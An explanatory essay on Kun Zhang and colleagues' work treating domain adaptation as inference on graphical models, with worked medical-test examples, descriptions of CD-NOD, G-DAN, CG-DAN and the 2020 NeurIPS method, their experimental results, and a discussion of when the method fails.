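# Kun Zhang's work on domain adaptation as inference on graphical models

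## What is domain adaptation, and how can a graph help to predict the missing labels?

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with differences between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, a hospital may train a diagnostic model on its own patients and then share it with a second hospital, where the patients are older and the scanners come from another maker. Each hospital is a domain, with its own probability distribution. A source domain has both features (the measurements, written X) and labels (the thing to predict, written Y). The target domain has only features, and the task is to predict its labels. Researchers call this version of the problem unsupervised domain adaptation because none of the target examples are labelled.

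Kun Zhang is a professor of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University and is affiliated with its machine learning department. He is also a visiting professor of machine learning at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in the United Arab Emirates. He works mainly on causal discovery, which means trying to work out from data what causes what, and on learning from data whose distribution changes.

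*Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*, a 2020 NeurIPS paper, is the fullest statement of Zhang's approach to domain adaptation. In it, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020) proposed learning a graph of which parts of the data distribution change from one domain to the next, then using the ordinary rules of probability to infer the missing labels from that graph.

### Why the task needs an assumption

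Unlabelled target data show how the features are distributed, P(X), but predicting labels requires the joint distribution P(X, Y), or at least the probability of each label given the features, P(Y | X). The target data cannot determine the joint distribution because infinitely many joint distributions share the same P(X), as Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*. The source data help only if the source and target distributions are related. If the joint distribution could change in any way, every label could be reversed in the target without changing the distribution of the features. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) write in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that without assumptions on how the joint distribution changes, "the task is impossible".

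The classic assumptions each allow one piece of the joint distribution to change and hold another piece still:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes, while P(Y | X) stays the same.
- Target shift (also called label shift or prior shift): P(Y) changes, while P(X | Y) stays the same.
- Conditional shift: P(X | Y) changes, while P(Y) stays the same.
- Generalized target shift: both P(Y) and P(X | Y) change.

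Covariate shift is the oldest and most popular of these, but Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that it does not guarantee successful learning on its own. The source and target features must also be distributed similarly, and some classifier available to the learner must do well in both domains. The usual remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Ben David and colleagues found pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, where this reweighting helps a great deal in one task and does serious damage in the other.

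If conditional shift can change P(X | Y) in any way, the target is as underdetermined as before. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2013) therefore limits this change. In its main case, the distribution of each class's features may move and stretch between domains but must otherwise keep its shape. Under some further conditions, the target's joint distribution is then identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the available data determines it uniquely.

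The choice among these assumptions has large practical effects. Zhang's lecture *A Causal Perspective of Learning under Heterogeneity* includes a test from the 2013 work on remote sensing images from two separate areas. A classifier trained on images from one area misclassified 20.73% of those from the other. Correcting for covariate shift did not change the error, and correcting for target shift reduced it to 20.41%. Allowing P(Y) to change and P(X | Y) to move and stretch reduced it to 11.96%. When the training and test areas were swapped, this last method reduced the error from 26.36% to 13.56%, while the two simpler corrections again did almost nothing.

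### One set of numbers, several answers

Suppose a test for a disease is right 90% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and half of the source patients are sick. Of 1,000 source patients, 500 are sick, and 450 of them test positive. The other 500 are healthy, and 50 of them test positive. So 450 of the 500 positives are sick, and a source patient who tests positive has a 90% chance of having the disease. In the target clinic, 18% of patients test positive, and nobody knows who is sick.

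Assume target shift, so that only the prevalence, p, has changed. The share of positives must then satisfy

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.18,

which gives p = 0.08 / 0.8, or 10%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, it breaks down when a test is exactly as likely to come out positive for healthy people as for sick ones, because the share of positives is then the same at every prevalence. Here it works. Of 1,000 target patients 100 are sick, and 90 of them test positive; 900 are healthy, and 90 of them test positive as well. By the standard formula for the predictive value of a test, which appears in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, a positive result now means 0.09 / 0.18, a 50% chance of disease. A model that carried the figure of 90% over from the source would be badly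 overconfident.

If we instead assume covariate shift, a positive result still means a 90% chance of disease, and the same 18% of positive results implies a prevalence of 24.4%. If we assume conditional shift, half of the patients are still sick, but the test now catches only 26% of them. This also produces 18% positives, but a positive result then means a 72% chance of disease. The target data fit all three assumptions equally well.

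Better statistics do not remove this difficulty. The same arithmetic can estimate how common each class is in the target if we replace the test with a trained classifier and the 90% with a table of the classifier's error rates. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which an iterative method, expectation-maximization, beat the error-table approach, and introduces another method that does better still on two standard image collections. But all these methods assume target shift, so if the test has deteriorated, even the more precise ones will get the prevalence wrong.

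### The mother distribution and the augmented graph

In the 2013 work, the analyst used background knowledge, usually of what causes what, to choose the kind of shift. The 2020 method is meant to infer it from the data instead. This usually requires at least two source domains, since what varies cannot be identified from a single one.

Zhang and colleagues assume that each domain's distribution, including the target's, is drawn independently from what they call a "mother" distribution. For example, the source clinics and the target clinic might be a random sample from a large population of possible clinics, each with its own prevalence and equipment. The labelled clinics show what varies between clinics and by how much. This limits what the target clinic can be like, and the target's unlabelled data narrow the possibilities further.

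A distribution over entire joint distributions is unwieldy, so the next step is to break the joint distribution into pieces with a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows connect the variables and no path of arrows leads back to its start. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its module is its conditional distribution given those parents. The joint distribution is the product of all the modules.

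The paper adds change variables, written θ, to this standard graph. A change variable is unobserved, and its value is constant within a domain but may differ between domains. It points to a module that differs between domains, and its value determines the form of that module in each domain. A module without a change variable is the same in every domain. Two domains that share the resulting augmented graph can therefore differ only in the values of θ.

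The paper's own example has a label and seven features. In any one domain the joint distribution is

P(X, Y | θ) = P(X₁ | θ₁) · P(Y | X₁, θ_Y) · P(X₂ | Y, X₄, θ₂) · P(X₃ | Y, X₂, θ₃) · P(X₄) · P(X₅ | Y) · P(X₆ | X₄, θ₆) · P(X₇ | X₃).

Five of these eight modules change between domains, while those of X₄, X₅ and X₇ stay the same. The change variables are independent of one another, so the method can learn how each module varies separately. When the changes in two modules depend on each other, the method merges their variables into a supernode, a group of variables treated as one node. Supernodes also suit images. For example, all the pixels of a handwritten digit can form a single node.

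Most of the formula turns out to be irrelevant to the label. To get the chance of a particular label given the features, one divides the product above by the sum of the same product over all possible labels. Any factor that does not contain Y appears in both places and cancels. The modules of X₁, X₄, X₆ and X₇ go, and what remains is

P(Y | X₁, θ_Y) · P(X₂ | Y, X₄, θ₂) · P(X₃ | Y, X₂, θ₃) · P(X₅ | Y).

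These are the modules of Y and of its children X₂, X₃ and X₅. X₆ and X₇ no longer appear, so we can drop them from the data. The change variables θ₁ and θ₆ are gone too, so we don't need to find out what their modules look like in the target. X₁ stays. Its distribution changes, but once we know a patient's value of X₁, how common that value is doesn't affect the prediction.

The five features that remain are the label's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents (X₁), its children (X₂, X₃, X₅) and its children's other parents, or spouses (X₄, and X₂ again because it is a parent of X₃). Given these, no other variable helps to predict the label.

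The older kinds of shift are special cases, distinguished by where the change variables point. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes covariate shift as change only in the label's parents, target shift as change only in the label itself, and conditional shift as change only in its children. The seven-feature example has all three at once. Some rival methods handle such cases by using only the features whose conditional distributions stay the same. Here they would discard X₂ and X₃, two of the label's three children, whereas the 2020 method can adapt their modules and keep using them.

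### Why the graph need not be causal

Although Zhang's field is causal discovery, the arrows in the augmented graph do not necessarily represent causes. The augmented graph encodes the same conditional independences as the true causal graph if the causal graph is known and has no hidden common causes, and the data are a fair sample. Zhang and colleagues do not require these conditions, and they give two examples in which the graphs differ.

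In one example, Y is a disease and X its symptoms, so Y causes X. The domains are clinics, and which clinic patients go to depends on how severe their symptoms are, so P(X) changes from clinic to clinic. P(Y | X) stays the same, because among people with the same symptoms, the choice of clinic does not depend on whether they have the disease. The compact description of these data has an arrow from X to Y and a change variable pointing at X. This graph is the right one for prediction, even though its arrow between X and Y reverses the causal direction.

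In the worked example, knowing that disease causes positive results is not enough to find the right answer, which also depends on how patients came to be in the data. Under target shift, the answer is 50%. But if the target clinic has few positives only because people with positive results tend to go elsewhere, the proportion of sick people among its positives is unchanged, and the answer is 90%.

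In the paper's other example, a hidden common cause influences both X and Y, but neither causes the other. The process that generates X varies across domains, so P(X | Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same. A graph with an arrow from Y to X and a change variable pointing at X fully describes this, even though Y does not cause X.

The graph is easier to obtain if it doesn't have to be interpreted causally. Finding causes in observational data requires strong assumptions, whereas the augmented graph records only which variables are conditionally independent and which modules vary, and the method can learn both from the source domains. But I think this also limits the graph, because it describes only variation across the available domains and doesn't cover a target that changes in some new way.

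### Predicting the labels

If someone supplied the values of the change variables in the target, prediction would be routine: put them into the modules and compute the chance of each label. Nobody does, so the method averages over them. Write x for all the feature values in the target, and xₖ and yₖ for the features and the unknown label of example k. The prediction rule is

P(yₖ | x) = ∫ P(yₖ | xₖ, θ) · P(θ | x) dθ.

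The first factor under the integral is the prediction for example k if the change variables have the value θ. The second is the weight of that value, its posterior probability given the unlabelled target data. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(θ | x) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ₖ Σ_y P(xₖ, y | θ).

Here P(θ) is the prior, which describes how the mother distribution spreads the values of θ across domains. The rest measures how well a given θ explains the target features. Since the labels are missing, the formula sums the probability of each example's features over every possible label, then multiplies the sums across examples. Each prediction therefore depends on the whole target domain through θ, and on the example's own features through xₖ. As in the previous section, θ₁ and θ₆ cancel, so they affect neither the prediction nor the weights of the other change variables.

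In the medical example, with target shift, the only change variable is the prevalence. Given thousands of target patients, nearly all the weight falls on prevalences close to 10%, and the rule reproduces the answer of 50%. With only 50 patients, nine of whom test positive, the averaging matters because the prevalence is uncertain. One standard error either side of the estimate spans prevalences from about 3% to about 17%, and the chance of disease after a positive test then ranges from under 25% to about 65%. The rule averages across that range, while a simpler method would use a single estimate.

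The formula also implies that unlabelled data are useless when the label has parents but no children. The sum over y then contains only P(y | parents, θ_Y), which adds up to one whatever θ_Y is. The target features therefore carry no information about how the label's module has changed, and the posterior of θ_Y equals its prior. In the lecture, Zhang makes a similar point about learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples, where the unlabelled points help when Y causes X but not when X causes Y.

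### When the data cannot settle the answer

Zhang and colleagues argue that the averaging can also help when the target's joint distribution is not identifiable, because the prior may still narrow the possibilities enough for a useful prediction. They call this "soft" identifiability. In their example, the numerical label Y follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance θ_Y. The single feature X is Y plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance θ_X. Both variances change between domains.

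In the target domain we observe only X, whose variance is θ_Y + θ_X. If that variance is 3, the label could contribute 2.9 and the noise 0.1, or the other way round, and X would have the same distribution in both cases. No method can separate the two contributions from the target data alone.

The paper gives θ_Y a gamma prior with shape 3 and scale 1, and θ_X a gamma prior with shape 1.5 and scale 1. Before any target data arrive, θ_Y has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.7. Suppose the target data then show that θ_Y and θ_X sum to 3. Because the two priors have the same scale, θ_Y's share of the sum follows a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 1.5, whatever the sum is. That share has mean 3 / 4.5, or two thirds, and standard deviation 0.20, so the posterior of θ_Y has mean 2 and standard deviation about 0.6.

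The drop from 1.7 to 0.6 is a real gain, and it leads to a definite prediction. If the variances are known, the best guess of the label is the feature value times the label's share of the variance. That share averages two thirds over the posterior, so a feature value of 3 gives a predicted label of 2.

The target data help only by fixing the sum, and they leave the beta distribution of the split unchanged. Zhang and colleagues remark that the posterior is narrow when the variance of X is small. This is true in absolute terms, because the posterior's standard deviation is always a fifth of the sum, but the posterior never narrows relative to the sum. A million more target examples would determine the sum to several decimal places without making the split any less uncertain.

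The prediction therefore depends on the prior. If the two gamma distributions are swapped, the same target data give θ_Y a posterior mean of 1, and the predicted label for a feature value of 3 is 1, half the earlier answer. The priors in this toy example are assumed, but in practice, knowledge of how θ varies has to come from the labelled source domains, where both variances can be estimated. Each source domain supplies only one draw of θ from the mother distribution, so two or three domains give only two or three draws, even if each contains many thousands of examples.

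## How are the graph and the changing distributions learned from data?

The 2020 method needs the augmented graph and a model of the forms that each changing module can take before it can apply the prediction rule. It learns the graph from the source domains only, because the graph includes the label and the target domain has no labels. It then fits the modules to the source and target data together.

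The 2020 method learns the graph with an extension of CD-NOD, a causal discovery algorithm that Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) present in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*. CD-NOD provides the tests that find edges and changing modules, and the rules that give edges a direction. The extension completes the graph when those rules leave some edges undirected.

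### Finding the modules that change

The procedure pools the source data and adds one variable, the domain index, which records which domain each example came from. Since the change variables are constant within a domain, the index can stand in for them. The procedure starts with an edge between every pair of variables, including the index. It then tests pairs for conditional independence and removes the edge between two variables if they are unrelated once we know the values of certain others.

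The method removes the edge between a variable and the domain index if the two are independent given some set of the other variables. When a variable's module is the same in every domain, its parents are such a set, because once we know their values, knowing the domain gives no further information about the variable. A variable that keeps its edge to the index therefore has a changing module.

Suppose two labelled clinics use the test from the medical example, which is right 90% of the time. Half of the patients are sick in the first clinic and 10% in the second. Then 50% of patients test positive in the first clinic and 18% in the second, so the test result depends on the clinic. But 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy patients test positive in both clinics, so the procedure removes the edge between the test result and the index. It keeps the edge between disease and the index because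 the disease rate still differs between clinics among patients with the same test result. Of those who test positive, 90% are sick in the first clinic and 50% in the second. The procedure has therefore identified target shift from the data, without assuming it in advance.

Tests for an edge between two ordinary variables can also condition on the index. Otherwise, variables that change together would look directly linked. For example, if one clinic has older patients and a brighter scanner than the other, age and brightness are correlated in the pooled data even if they are unrelated within each clinic. Conditioning on the clinic removes this correlation.

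The tests must be able to detect relationships of any shape. If a measurement averages 5, 9 and 5 in three equally large clinics numbered 1 to 3, its linear correlation with the clinic number is zero, even though clinic 2 differs from the others. Huang and colleagues use a kernel-based test, which can detect nonlinear dependence, and warn that tests based on partial correlation may fail. They also assume that effects do not cancel out and hide a dependence. If that assumption fails, the procedure may miss some of the changing modules.

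### Turning edges into arrows

The easiest edges to orient have a changing module at only one end. In the two-clinic example, there are edges between the index and disease and between disease and the test result, but none between the index and the test result. The test result is independent of the index once we know who is sick, so the edge points from disease to the test result. If they were independent even without knowing who is sick, the edge would point from the test result to disease.

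When the modules at both ends change, CD-NOD relies on the assumption that they change independently. Suppose that prevalence and the accuracy of the test both vary, and that four clinics have every combination of two prevalences and two accuracies:

| Prevalence | Test accuracy | Share of positive results | Share of positives who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
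| 10% | 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 10% | 70% | 34% | 21% |

If the arrow runs from disease to the test, the first two columns describe the modules, and these change independently, so a clinic's prevalence doesn't help predict its accuracy. If the arrow is reversed, the last two columns describe the modules, and these are related. The two clinics with the most positives are also the two where a positive result is most likely to mean disease.

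Huang and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. They represent each module in each domain as a point in a space of functions, then measure how closely the two modules' changes across domains are related. They choose the direction with the lower score. The score cannot distinguish the directions when there are only two source domains, because any two modules that differ between two domains change together, so the normalized score equals 1, its maximum, in both directions.

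Sometimes the changes are dependent in both directions. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that an unobserved factor, constant within each domain, influences both variables. They leave the edge between them undirected. The 2020 method merges two such variables into a supernode.

Other edges, often those between variables whose modules never change, stay undirected because several graphs fit the data equally well. A causal discovery method must report such edges as unresolved, but the 2020 method can pick any of the graphs because they all describe the same joint distribution. Since its arrows need not represent causal relations, it also drops CD-NOD's assumptions about sampling and hidden common causes.

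The method assumes that all the domains share a single graph, which one reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper called "very arguable in real cases". The domains can still differ somewhat, because CD-NOD allows a link to vanish in some of them. The graph keeps the arrow, but in those domains the change variable takes a value at which the parent has no effect. An arrow that exists only in the target is a harder case, since the source domains would contain no evidence of it.

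In the code that Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020) released, the Wi-Fi experiments use a learned graph, while the experiments on handwritten digits assume a graph with one arrow from the label to the image. The digit experiments therefore test how well the method models and infers changes, but not how well it learns the graph.

### From mixtures of domains to a shared generator

The graph shows which modules change, but not what they may change into. In 2015, Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf approached this problem in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* by asking what a learner should transfer when different causal modules change. Under covariate shift, the source predictor P(Y | X) still holds. If X causes Y and P(Y | X) changes, it is best to average the source predictors. Under target shift, the learner should combine the source predictors with weights that depend on the example's features.

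The paper focuses on the case where Y causes X and both P(Y) and P(X | Y) change. It assumes that each class's feature distribution in the target is a weighted mixture of that class's distributions in the source domains. The method chooses the weights that best reproduce the target's features, and it recovers the target's joint distribution if the classes satisfy a linear independence condition. The best version of the method reached 51.7% accuracy on product reviews, compared with 48.4% for a classifier trained on the pooled source data. On object images, it had the highest accuracy for two of the four target domains.

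However, a mixture describes many gradual changes poorly. Mixing upright digits with digits rotated by 45° produces no digits rotated by 20°. To describe a domain of digits rotated by 20°, the model needs a quantity that corresponds to the angle.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks*, introduced such a quantity. Their Generative Domain Adaptation Network, or G-DAN, produces features by the formula

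X = g(Y, E; θ).

Here E is random noise with the same distribution in every domain, and g is a neural network that all domains share. Only θ differs between domains. In photographs, for example, θ might be the illumination, while g describes how an object of a given class looks under a given light.

Training adjusts g and each domain's θ together until generated data resemble real data. The network must match the joint distribution of features and labels in a source domain, but it can match only the distribution of features in the target. Gong and colleagues measure the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of a large family of functions over real and generated samples. With a suitable family, the discrepancy between two distributions is zero only if they are identical.

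### When can the network recover the changes?

Gong and colleagues prove three propositions about G-DAN, each with its own conditions.

Proposition 1 assumes that different values of the true changing parameters always produce different distributions P(X | Y), and that the network matches the source distributions perfectly, given unlimited data. Under these assumptions, two domains with the same learned θ must have the same true parameters, so θ captures everything that changes. The proposition doesn't guarantee that a value of θ between two learned ones corresponds to any realistic domain.

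Proposition 2 gives a minimum number of source domains. Suppose that θ has d dimensions and that the mean of the features is linear in θ:

E[X | Y] = Aθ + h(Y).

Recovering θ up to a one-to-one transformation then requires at least d + 1 source domains. With d = 1, the means lie on a line, which two points determine. With d = 2, they lie on a plane, which takes three points that are not all on one line. In general, the source domains' values of θ must not all fit into a space of fewer than d dimensions. A second condition, on A and h(Y), ensures that each dimension of θ has its own effect on the means.

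Proposition 3 covers a single source domain and a label with finitely many classes. Take any two values θ and θ′, and any two weights λ and λ′ that are not both zero, and form for each class c the combination

λ P(X | Y = c; θ) + λ′ P(X | Y = c; θ′).

If these combinations are always linearly independent across classes, then matching the target's feature distribution also recovers P(X | Y) and P(Y) there.

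The condition rules out a change that swaps two classes, because the two classes would then have the same combination when both weights equal 1. The condition also fails for the medical test whenever the accuracy can change. The distributions of a positive-or-negative result differ in only one number, the probability of a positive, so the differences between them, which are the combinations with weights 1 and −1, are all multiples of one another. This is why the same 18% of positive results could fit several explanations. Richer features such as images can satisfy the condition more easily, but nobody can check it directly on an unlabelled target.

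The tests on rotated digits illustrate the gap that Proposition 1 leaves. Gong and colleagues trained G-DAN with a one-dimensional θ on two domains, one of upright digits and the other of digits rotated by 45°. Values of θ between the two learned ones produced digits at intermediate angles. When the second domain was at 90°, the network still fitted both domains well, but the values in between did not produce rotated digits. Evidently, two distant domains can be connected in many ways, and fitting both well does not ensure that the network learns the right one.

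They also used G-DAN to adapt between two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, which differ slightly in scale. G-DAN reached 95.9% accuracy. The best competing method, CoGAN, reached 95.7%, which is too close to rank the two methods, and four other methods scored between 81.1% and 91.3%.

### Splitting the generator by module

G-DAN models all the features at once, so θ has to describe every change in the data, which can require many domains by the count in Proposition 2. Five modules change in the seven-feature example from the 2020 paper. If each change had one dimension, a joint model would need at least six source domains in the linear case, whereas a model of a single module would need only two.

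The Causal G-DAN, or CG-DAN, splits the network in this way. Each feature has its own small network,

Xᵢ = gᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Eᵢ; θᵢ),

and only the changing modules need a θᵢ. In the source domains, the error of the whole model is the sum of the errors of the modules, so it is possible to train them separately. The split also makes new combinations meaningful. If modules change independently, we can combine the scanner of one clinic with the patient population of another and get a plausible third clinic.

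Gong and colleagues learned the graph with a modified version of CD-NOD when they had several source domains. When they had a single source domain, they used PC, a standard causal discovery algorithm, and required that no feature be a parent of the label. They grouped variables joined by undirected edges into one node, much like the supernodes in the 2020 method.

They compared the two networks on Wi-Fi localization. The task is to locate a device in a hallway, divided into 119 grid cells, from the strength of the signals it receives. The same device collected data in three periods, t1, t2 and t3. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 3 metres of the true position. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for both networks, for kernel ridge regression without adaptation, and for two older adaptation methods. One of these, conditional transferable components, is also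 by Gong, Zhang and others.

| Transfer | No adaptation | Surrogate kernels | Conditional transferable components | G-DAN | CG-DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1→t2 | 80.84 | 90.36 | 89.36 | 86.33 | 91.66 |
| t1→t3 | 76.44 | 94.97 | 94.80 | 83.91 | 93.17 |
| t2→t3 | 67.12 | 85.83 | 87.92 | 82.65 | 89.01 |

CG-DAN beats G-DAN on all three transfers, by between 5 and 9 points. Both older methods do better than CG-DAN on t1→t3, although Gong and colleagues write that it outperforms previous methods on these tasks. On the other two transfers, CG-DAN beats the better older method by about one point, which is less than CG-DAN's standard deviation.

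Some of CG-DAN's gain over G-DAN may come from its extra flexibility, since it had a separate θ for each changing module, while G-DAN had a single number to describe all the changes in the signals. A G-DAN with a higher-dimensional θ would have been a useful control. In a separate test of transfer between devices, which included G-DAN but not CG-DAN, conditional transferable components did better than G-DAN in all three hallways.

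### A distribution over the change variables

The 2018 networks learn a single value of θ for each domain, so they cannot represent how common different values are across domains or how uncertain θ remains given the target data. The prediction rule of the 2020 method needs both. Its latent-variable conditional GAN keeps the per-module networks of CG-DAN but treats θ as a random variable, with a prior P(θ) that represents the mother distribution and an approximate posterior q(θ) for each domain.

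A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. It is usually trained against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish generated samples from real ones. A conditional GAN also takes the values of other variables as input, here the parents and θ.

Computing the exact posterior is intractable, so Zhang and colleagues use variational inference, which looks for the best approximation within a manageable family of distributions. It rests on the inequality

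log P(data | model) ≥ E_q[log P(data | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ P(θ)).

The data are the features and labels of the source domains and the features of the target. The first term on the right is high when values of θ drawn from q explain the data well. The second term subtracts the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the prior, a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior. The two sides of the inequality differ by the divergence of q from the true posterior, so adjusting q to raise the right-hand side brings q closer to that posterior.

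However, a GAN can't evaluate the first term, because it can produce samples but can't compute the probability of a given example. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the likelihood with a discrepancy between real and generated samples, as in G-DAN. They compare joint distributions in the source domains and feature distributions in the target domain.

This makes training possible but weakens the interpretation of q as a posterior. A log-likelihood is a sum over examples, so it outweighs the prior more as the number of target patients grows, and q narrows. A discrepancy is an average, so it does not grow with the number of patients. The model's remaining uncertainty about the prevalence in a clinic therefore depends on the weight given to the discrepancy as well as on the evidence.

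The trained networks can generate features from labels, but predicting the target labels requires the reverse. The method therefore generates artificial target data with known labels and trains an ordinary classifier on them. In the medical example, if q concentrates on a prevalence of 10%, about half of the artificial patients who test positive are sick, so the classifier learns that a patient who tests positive has about a 50% chance of being sick. If the values of θ used to generate the data are drawn from q, the classifier also roughly averages over them, as the prediction rule requires.

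One reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper asked why they had not used Gaussian processes, a standard way to put a probability distribution over functions. They answered that a GAN is more flexible, especially for images, and agreed that Gaussian processes may work well in some settings.

### Generating images without losing the ambiguous ones

Training a classifier on artificial data is safe only if the data reproduce the overlap between classes. AC-GAN, a popular conditional GAN for images, fails to do this. It rewards the generator when an auxiliary classifier recognizes the intended class of each image, so the generator learns to avoid ambiguous images. In *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, Gong, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to a missing term in AC-GAN's objective. They proved that even when the overall distribution of images is correct, the auxiliary classifier's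 reward favours a generator that assigns each image to its most likely class with certainty. For example, if 90% of the patients with a certain scan are sick, all the artificial patients with that scan would be sick.

They add a second classifier, trained only on generated images, that also tries to recognize the class. The generator is trained to make this classifier fail, which restores the missing term. In one test, Gong and colleagues made two groups of digits, one of zeros and ones and the other of zeros and twos, so half of the images were zeros and could belong to either group. AC-GAN produced fewer zeros as the weight on its classifier increased, while the twin version stayed close to the true share at every weight. The 2020 method uses this twin version for its images.

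### The relation to CausalGAN

*CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) built a generator from conditional GANs arranged along a graph before both CG-DAN and Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper. It gave each variable its own network, which takes the variable's parents and independent noise as inputs. The meta-reviewer of the 2020 paper pointed out that *CausalGAN* had done this first, except for the added θ, and asked Zhang and colleagues to discuss the connection.

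Kocaoglu and colleagues had a different aim, which was to sample from the results of interventions. For example, if their model sets the label "mustache" to true without changing gender, it generates women with mustaches, who do not appear in the training photographs. They assume that the causal graph is given, and they train on a single distribution, so their model does not represent changes between domains. They note that a graph with some arrows reversed still gives correct conditional distributions if it respects the independences in the data, and that only its results for interventions are wrong. Domain adaptation needs only the conditional distributions.

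## How well does the 2020 method work, and when does it fail?

The 2020 method is robust only in a limited sense. It uses unlabelled target data to adjust to a shift, and if its model is right, its predictions are the best possible on average over the domains that the mother distribution could produce. But it has no worst-case guarantee, which would limit the error in every domain of some class. It may therefore do much worse than its average in an unusual clinic, and nobody can measure the error there without labels.

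### The four experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, Wi-Fi signals, blood cells and images of digits. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for their method, the best other method that allows for shifts, and the best classifier trained on the pooled labelled source data. The other methods all date from 2020 or earlier.

| Test | 2020 method | Best other method that allows for shifts | Best pooled classifier |
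|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 sources | 93.1 | 86.6 | 83.8 |
| Simulation, 4 sources | 85.4 | 79.1 | 70.1 |
| Simulation, 9 sources | 83.9 | 80.0 | 71.8 |
| Wi-Fi, target t1 | 70.8 | 46.8 | 42.9 |
| Wi-Fi, target t2 | 84.5 | 45.0 | 48.7 |
| Wi-Fi, target t3 | 83.0 | 43.6 | 41.0 |
| Blood cells, 3 sources | 96.8 | 91.6 | 95.7 |
| Blood cells, 5 sources | 97.1 | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Digits, target MNIST | 96.6 | 97.9 | 94.9 |
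| Digits, target MNIST-M | 89.9 | 68.7 | 59.6 |
| Digits, target SVHN | 89.3 | 81.6 | 77.1 |

The simulated data came from the seven-feature graph, with a random neural network for each module and 500 examples per domain. Zhang and colleagues repeated each test ten times. The method had the highest average accuracy in every test, but accuracy varied a lot between repetitions, with standard deviations of 7 to 11 points for the method and 13 to 16 for its two strongest rivals. Of the six significance tests against those rivals, only one gave a p-value below 0.05. That value, 0.009, would narrowly miss the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083 for six tests. Still, ten repetitions are enough to detect only large differences, and the method was ahead in all six comparisons.

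The other methods tested in the simulation included two versions of the mixture approach that Zhang published in 2015, which scored between 68% and 75%. The generator did much better than these mixtures of source domains, although the data suited it well. One reviewer objected that the simulations matched the method's assumptions exactly. Zhang and colleagues replied that they meant the simulations to verify that the method works as intended.

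The same reviewer asked why accuracy was highest with only two sources. Zhang and his coauthors explained that the experiments used different, randomly generated targets for each number of sources. With the same targets, accuracy was 81.0% with two sources, 82.9% with four and 83.9% with nine. The 93.1% in the table for two sources therefore reflects easier targets, and extra source domains helped only slightly.

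The method's largest leads are on Wi-Fi localization. The task this time had 19 possible places, with two time periods as labelled sources and a third as the target. No other method in the comparison reached 49% accuracy. The graphs the method learned from the three pairs of periods were almost identical, which supports the assumption that the domains share a graph. However, the comparison leaves out CG-DAN and conditional transferable components, both of which did well in the 2018 Wi-Fi tests. Their 2018 scores aren't comparable, because those tests had a single source and counted any answer within 3 metres as correct. So it is unclear how much of the lead comes from treating θ as a random variable, the main addition in 2020.

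The blood-cell test involved recognizing lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from seven cell-surface markers, with each of 29 patients serving in turn as the target. The 2020 method beat a pooled neural network by only about one point, while the other methods that allowed for shifts all did worse than that network, by 3 to 17 points. Adaptation can evidently make results worse when pooling already works well, but the 2020 method avoided this here.

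The digit test used four collections: MNIST, MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and SynthDigits (computer-generated digits). The strongest competing method, Soft-Max, learns features from which a second network cannot tell the domains apart. Soft-Max did slightly better than the 2020 method on MNIST, but worse by 21 points on MNIST-M and 8 points on SVHN. Because the two methods used different classifier networks, it is cleaner to compare the 2020 method with a pooled version of its own classifier, which it beat by 30 points on MNIST-M and 22 on SVHN.

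Zhang and colleagues assumed the graph in this test rather than learning it from data. When a reviewer called the two-variable set-up "a bit odd", they replied that their procedure would produce the same arrow from label to image, because the proportions of the digits don't change between the collections.

### Changes that the source domains do not show

When a reviewer asked what happens if the target changes in ways that none of the source domains do, Zhang and colleagues replied that this violates the assumption of a common mother distribution and that the method "may fail".

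The medical example shows how badly. Suppose the labelled clinics differ only in prevalence, and the test is right 90% of the time in all of them. The method concludes that the test's module is fixed. In the target clinic, 10% of patients are sick and the test still catches 90% of them, but it now gives a false positive for 30% of healthy patients instead of 10%. Of 1,000 patients, 90 sick and 270 healthy ones test positive, which makes 36%. The method can explain this only by a higher prevalence:

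0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.36,

so p = 32.5%. It then puts the chance of disease after a positive test at 0.2925 / 0.36, or 81%, when the true figure is 25%.

The target data contain no sign of the mistake, because a prevalence of 32.5% fits the share of positives perfectly. Adding more patients only narrows the method's uncertainty around the wrong prevalence.

The same failure can occur even if the target comes from the mother distribution, as another reviewer pointed out. Suppose one clinic in ten has a faulty test. The chance that three source clinics all have sound tests is 0.9³, or 73%, and the method would then treat the test as fixed. With nine source clinics, the chance is still 39%. A user can hold out each labelled clinic in turn and treat it as the target, but this checks only for the kinds of change the labelled clinics contain.

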